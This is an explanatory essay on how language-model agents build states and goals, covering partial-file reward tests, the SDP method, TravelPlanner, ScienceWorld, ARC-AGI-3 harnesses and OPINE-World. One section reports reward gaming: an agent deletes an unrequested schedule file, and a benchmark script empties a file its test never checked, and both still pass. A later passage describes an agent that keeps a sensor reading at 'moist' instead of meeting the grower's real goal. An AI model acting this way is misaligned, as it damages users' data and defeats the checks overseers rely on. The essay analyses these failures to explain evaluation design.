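This robot can also ask questions. During training, a language model played a user who gave vague instructions and then clarified them. In simulated tests of this kind, the robot succeeded 56.9% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the best commercial model. Asking helps the robot find out which object the user wants, but the simulated user's wishes were limited to objects already in the scene. Mi and colleagues note that real people may introduce new goals halfway through a task.

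### When a test reads only some of the files

An agent that works on a computer often gets its reward from a test that runs after it has finished. Let w be the full condition of the computer, f(w) the part that the test reads, and c the rule that turns this part into a score. The reward is then

R(w) = c(f(w))

Two conditions with the same f(w) get the same reward, so the test merges them as a state abstraction would. If the test inspects only certain files, the possible contents of those files form the state space for the goal.

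Suppose the grower's agent has to schedule water for bed 3 on Mondays, and the test reads only the file with that bed's schedule. An agent that also deletes the schedule for bed 4 gets full marks. Similarly, the VeriHarm-Bench script described earlier emptied a file that its original test didn't check, and it passed.

This reverses the grower's earlier problem, in which her reward depended on roots that the controller couldn't see. Here the agent's text may show that bed 4's schedule is gone, but the test can't detect this. A better memory or a more capable model wouldn't change the reward, but a second test that read bed 4's file would.

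### An agent that writes its own states

Jeong and colleagues want language agents to have explicit states, but argue that no single list of states could serve every goal. Suppose two visits to an online shop differ only in whether there is fertiliser in the basket. An agent that has to buy the fertiliser must distinguish them, but one that has to summarise the product description can treat them as the same state. Whether the agent has read the customer reviews, on the other hand, could matter for the summary but not for the purchase. A map from histories to states that kept every distinction any goal might need would merge almost no histories, so they conclude that each goal g needs its own map, φ_g.

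In state abstraction, the right way to merge states is already known to depend on the reward. These agents face a further difficulty because the user specifies the goal in a request, after the designer has finished building the agent. Jeong and colleagues also claim that without a fixed set of states, the transition function is undefined. This seems too strong, because the history processes described earlier define the probability of each next observation without reference to a goal. The agent does lack a short list of recurring situations, which would make it easier to measure progress or work out which action caused a failure.

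The State-Centric Decision Process (SDP) builds a list of states during the task. Each state is a predicate, a statement in ordinary language that the agent can check against what it observes. The process has four operators, which in most of the experiments are instructions to the same language model.

| Operator | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| PROPOSE | the current state and the goal | the next predicate to make true |
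| REALIZE | the current state and that predicate | an action |
| VALIDATE | the remaining predicates and the new observation | how many of them, in order, are now true |
| REPLAN | the current state, the goal and the record so far | a new list of predicates |

For the watering schedule, repeated use of PROPOSE might produce the predicates "the file for bed 3 is open", "the file lists Monday" and "the file is saved". REALIZE then writes a command for the first predicate, and VALIDATE checks the result. If one command edits and saves the file, VALIDATE can return 2 and the agent skips a step. If VALIDATE returns 0, the agent tries another action for the same predicate. After a set number of failures, REPLAN replaces the rest of the plan. The predicates that pass become "certified" states.

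Jeong and colleagues prove that the resulting sequence has the Markov property, given the current state and the remaining plan, by assuming that the environment's response depends on the past only through these two things. Suppose an earlier command filled the computer's disk, so the file can't be saved. Neither the current state nor the plan mentions the disk, so the assumption fails. States written as sentences may still leave out something that affects what happens next.

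### What the travel results measure

TravelPlanner is a benchmark in which an agent plans trips subject to a budget and other requirements. SDP's plans met 97.4% of the hard constraints, such as budget and room type, and 93.8% of the plans met every hard constraint. The final pass rate was lower because some plans failed other requirements.

| Method | Language model | Hard constraints met | Plans meeting all hard constraints | Final pass rate |
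|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 61.7% | 7.2% |
| GoalAct | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7% | 56.1% | 15.0% |
| ATLAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.6% | 74.4% | 44.4% |
| SDP | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.4% | 93.8% | 61.7% |
| SDP | GPT-4o | 97.4% | 93.9% | 65.6% |

Five of the nine methods in the full comparison used the same model as the first SDP run, but ATLAS, the strongest of the nine, used a different one. SDP's margin over ATLAS may therefore be partly due to the difference in models.

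A more important reason for caution is that the researchers wrote the eight kinds of predicate for TravelPlanner themselves, including outbound transport, accommodation and the budget check. A fixed rule built each plan from the trip's length and cities, giving 11 predicates for a three-day trip to one city and 23 for a seven-day trip to three cities. Before each choice, their software also removed every option that would violate a constraint the official evaluator checks. The language model then chose from at most 30 valid options, whereas the other methods had to find valid options themselves.

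Designers who knew the evaluator's rules had already put the relevant distinctions into the program, so the high score is much better evidence that well-chosen states help than that an agent can choose them.

ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments, is a better test because the language model wrote predicates such as "The agent's inventory contains a metal pot". SDP averaged 59.2 and the next best method 47.9, both using GPT-4. SDP's lead was largest on long tasks. The researchers estimate that SDP would have scored 15.7 without validation. However, the final predicate was that the task score had reached 100, and the simulator computed that score.

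### Does a certified state mean what the user meant?

States written in words help the grower because they can refer to things nobody gave the agent a variable for, such as the roots in "the roots in bed 3 are healthy." She could also read the proposed list before the agent acts and object to a step, which would be much harder with a vector of numbers. The SDP experiments don't test this kind of review.

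But the agent still has to decide whether the sentence is true. When it certified the goal, its answer was correct in 79% of runs on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. When it had to answer without certification, it was correct in 41% and 19% of runs. Certification is therefore informative, but it can be quite unreliable even when every question has a known answer.

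In ScienceWorld, Jeong and colleagues deliberately relaxed the check for predicates such as "The location of X is known to the agent". The check could pass when the agent entered a new room, even if it hadn't yet seen the object, because otherwise the agent got stuck when the object was inside a closed container. The change is a sensible way to keep the agent moving, but it means a predicate can be certified as true when it is false in its ordinary sense.

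Even if the agent checks its predicates perfectly, they may not capture what the user meant. Suppose it turns "keep the plants healthy" into "the moisture reading is normal" and "the leaves are green". Both may be true of a bed with rotted roots if somebody has trimmed the yellow leaves. The language model that chose these predicates also checks them, so it may repeat its misunderstanding. The grower could add "and check the roots", but only if she notices that the plan omits them.

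### Games that don't explain themselves

Chollet (2026) introduced the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March to test whether an agent can work out both the situation and the goal for itself. In each small, turn-based game, the agent receives a picture and a list of available actions, but no explanation of what the shapes represent, what the actions do or how to win. Human testers could solve every game, whereas the leading AI systems scored below 1% at first.

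ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on efficiency as well as success. The human baseline for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for a level is the number of human actions divided by the number of AI actions, squared, with a maximum of 1. An agent that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 therefore scores 25%.

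Scores have risen very quickly, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with its Standard harness, which lets the model choose what notes to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest results, from December, when GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider's adapter. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

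OpenAI's tests of an earlier model show why the harness matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the model's reasoning between actions and compacting old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the reasoning after each action, so the model lost its working ideas about the game. The Decoder reports scores of 7.8% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. This is nearly a fivefold increase, more than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

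| System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | official | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | provider adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | provider adapter | 100% |

Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. A test with Duke University supports this distinction. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

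### How OPINE-World finds states and goals

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system whose steps are easier to inspect. It uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to develop three descriptions of a game at once. Notes in ordinary language record possible objects, rules and goals, including ideas still too vague to program. A table of beliefs tallies the effects each action has had on each type of object. A Python program turns the picture into a list of objects, predicts rewards and the effects of actions, and searches for a winning sequence.

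After each action, the system compares the program's prediction with what happened. If they differ, the language model revises the program until it reproduces the recorded transitions and rewards. The system then either follows a plan that should reach the goal or explores something the program doesn't yet account for. A failed plan reveals an error in the program that matters for reaching the goal.

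The belief table helps the system notice missing distinctions. For an effect e that has occurred C(e) times in n trials, with m possible effects, it estimates the probability as

q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n)

It then measures how uncertain these estimates are on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose it has waited ten times on "moist" soil, which stayed moist five times and dried five times. Each estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. The games are deterministic, so such a mixture suggests that "moist" covers two different situations. If the system separates the trials by whether the previous action was watering, each group has five identical results and the uncertainty falls to about 0.59. It has distinguished wet soil from damp soil without an expert defining them. In the original greenhouse, where moist soil dries by chance, the same mixture would be misleading, and Courtis and colleagues say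 that random environments would require significant extensions.

In one of the games, ft09, clicking a square changes its colour, and marks on neighbouring squares show which colour it should have. The agent can click any of 4,096 points and has to discover that the squares are objects, that clicking advances their colours in a fixed order, and that matching the marks completes the level. The language model writes the matching rule as a condition in the program, which can then plan towards meeting it.

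OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4%, compared with 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Without the belief table, it completed 12 games and scored 58.2%, and it often failed because it never discovered a rule it needed. These are strong results for systems that construct their own states, although anyone building a system has access to the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several higher scores on the same games, including 100% for Tycho. ARC Prize warns that the scores are self-reported, and the entries use different language models, so we can't tell from the ranking which method is best.

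An agent in these games can discover relevant states and an unstated goal, but the game's code still defines success and returns a reward when the agent achieves it. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent receives these rewards without being shown the reward function.

This means a wrong guess about the goal can be corrected. Suppose every mark on the first level of ft09 called for red. "Make all the squares red" and "match the marks" would then fit the evidence equally well. A later level with a blue mark would show which goal was right, because the code would not reward making every square red. The designer in the corridor example had two possible reasons for choosing the third cell, and nothing in her agent's new model could distinguish them in this way.

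People can also work out the games' goals by playing. Chollet explains that the games rely only on "Core Knowledge", basic ideas that people bring to any task, and that human testing helped set their difficulty. Nobody designed the grower's bed to reveal what she wants. If an agent's reward comes from a program that reads the moisture probe, the agent might discover wet soil, damp soil, root rot and iron shortages on its own, and use what it has learned to keep the reading at "moist".
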